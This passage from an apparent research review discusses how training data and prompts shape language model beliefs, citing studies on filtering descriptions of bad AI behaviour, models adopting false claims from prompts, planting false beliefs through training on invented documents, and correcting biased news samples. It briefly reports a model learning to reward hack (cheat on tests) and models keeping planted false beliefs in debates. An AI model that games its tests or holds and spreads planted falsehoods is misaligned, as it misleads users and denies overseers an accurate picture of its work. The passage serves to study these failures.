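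Leaving such material in may also make a model easier to control. Tice and colleagues trained one model with added examples of bad AI behaviour. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action less often than either the filtered model or the default, which fits the work on toxic text that they cite. A possible reason is that developers can suppress a kind of behaviour more precisely if the model represents it clearly. For example, Wu and Shi could steer Gemma's ratings of malice only because its activity for malicious motives differed from its activity for dutiful ones.

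Neither line of evidence comes from removing descriptions of human cruelty in general. One concerns insults on a forum, which are a small part of human misconduct, and in the other, Tice and colleagues filtered text about machines. Filtering had some benefit of its own, since their filtered base model chose the misaligned action less often than the default model. But the results give little reason to expect a model to become kinder, or better informed about people, if it never read about the worst things they do.

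### False claims in a prompt

A model that has already learned the truth may still go along with a false claim in its prompt. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, tested base models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters on factual sentences such as "The capital of Germany is". They put another sentence in front and measured how much it raised the score of a wrong answer:

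change = score with the added sentence − score without it

These scores are the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. When the added sentence gave a false answer, such as calling Munich the capital, the wrong answer's score rose by 9.69 in the smallest model and by 2.30 in the largest. Larger models were much more resistant, but a rise of 2.30 still makes a word about ten times as likely relative to any word whose score stays the same. Irrelevant words affected larger models more. Adding the single word "Calculator" at the start raised that word's score by 0.82 in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest.

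Size helps less when a prompt gives several consistent examples of a false rule. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, wrote 3,500 such prompts about subjects such as physics, biology and history, each followed by a question about the real world. Among answers that matched either the truth or the false rule, the share that were true fell slightly, from 27.6% in the smallest Qwen3 base model (0.6 billion parameters) to 24.1% in one with 14 billion. Over the same range, accuracy on an ordinary test of learning from examples rose from 45% to 72%, so larger models were better at picking up the rule but no better at judging whether it applied.

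Among newer commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the true answer 55% of the time, Kimi K3 45% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%. Some of these errors may come from misreading what the user wanted. The prompts contain hints that the rule is someone's private theory but no statement that it is false, and following the pattern in a set of examples is usually right.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, looked inside Qwen3-8B for signs that it recognised such claims as false. They translated activity in the model's middle layers into the words it points towards. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more often when the prompt contained a false claim than when it was empty. If the model used the claim in its answer, it almost always mentioned that the claim came from the prompt. After they trained a copy of the model on invented documents about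 the claim, these signs of doubt largely disappeared for that claim but remained for others.

This suggests that a model often answers as if a prompt's claims were true without coming to believe them. But the ordinary probe in Slocum and colleagues' study classified claims from a prompt as true, so the two methods gave conflicting results. The studies used different models, and neither method directly measures belief.

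Training also partly determines how differently a model treats claims in its prompt and claims stored in its parameters. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen on documents about false claims, placing each document after a prompt that stated the claim. They then gave the model new claims in prompts and counted how often it acted on them without mentioning the prompt. The rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000.

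True evidence in a prompt has the same limits as false evidence. If a user supplies the results of a field experiment on lost wallets, the model may give a better answer, but its parameters stay the same and the next user gets the old answer. The evidence may not change the model's answer even within the conversation. When Claude argued for the truth in debates with the models trained on false documents, they usually kept their planted beliefs.

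### Correcting a selective record

The invented collection of passages about strangers shows what a model would need to correct a slant in its parameters. The stranger does something harmful in 60% of the news reports, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, while the true rate is 2%. Let s be how many times likelier a newspaper is to report a harmful encounter than a harmless one. Then

true odds of harm = odds of harm in the news / s

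If s is 73.5, the true odds are 1.5/73.5, or about 0.02 to 1, which gives the correct rate of 2%. If the model thinks s is only 20, it gets 7%. If it treats the news as a fair sample, it is assuming s is 1, and it gets 60%. More news reports make the 60% more precise but don't reveal s.

The model therefore needs other text that conflicts with the news, such as diaries or crime surveys, to discover that the news is selective. It also needs clues about how large the selection effect is. A survey may give the true rate directly, but an editor's memoir or a journalism textbook could also help a model estimate s. A more capable model should be better at combining such clues, just as GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at locating hidden cities.

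Finally, something has to lead the model to apply the correction. It may have learned what both the news and the surveys report and still answer as the news does. Commercial models, for example, describe China's government differently in Chinese and English. In *Shallow Beliefs*, the invented documents explained that reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws in their tests. Developers have used similar explanations in prompts to stop bad behaviour from spreading, but the documents did not have this effect. The model had learned the explanation but apparently did not apply it while learning to cheat.

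Post-training can teach a model to judge when a rule applies. Li and colleagues trained four models on pairs of prompts in which a rule from the examples either did or did not apply to the question. This raised the models' accuracy on questions about the real world by 9.2% on average and made them better at following examples when they should. Developers could presumably use similar training to teach models to consider how a source chose what to report before generalising from it.

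Such training would help only if the model had something to estimate s from. For Americans, it could use crime surveys, diaries and studies of news coverage. For a community known mainly through reports of its wars and famines, the training text may contain little to compare those reports with, and a larger model would learn from the same reports.
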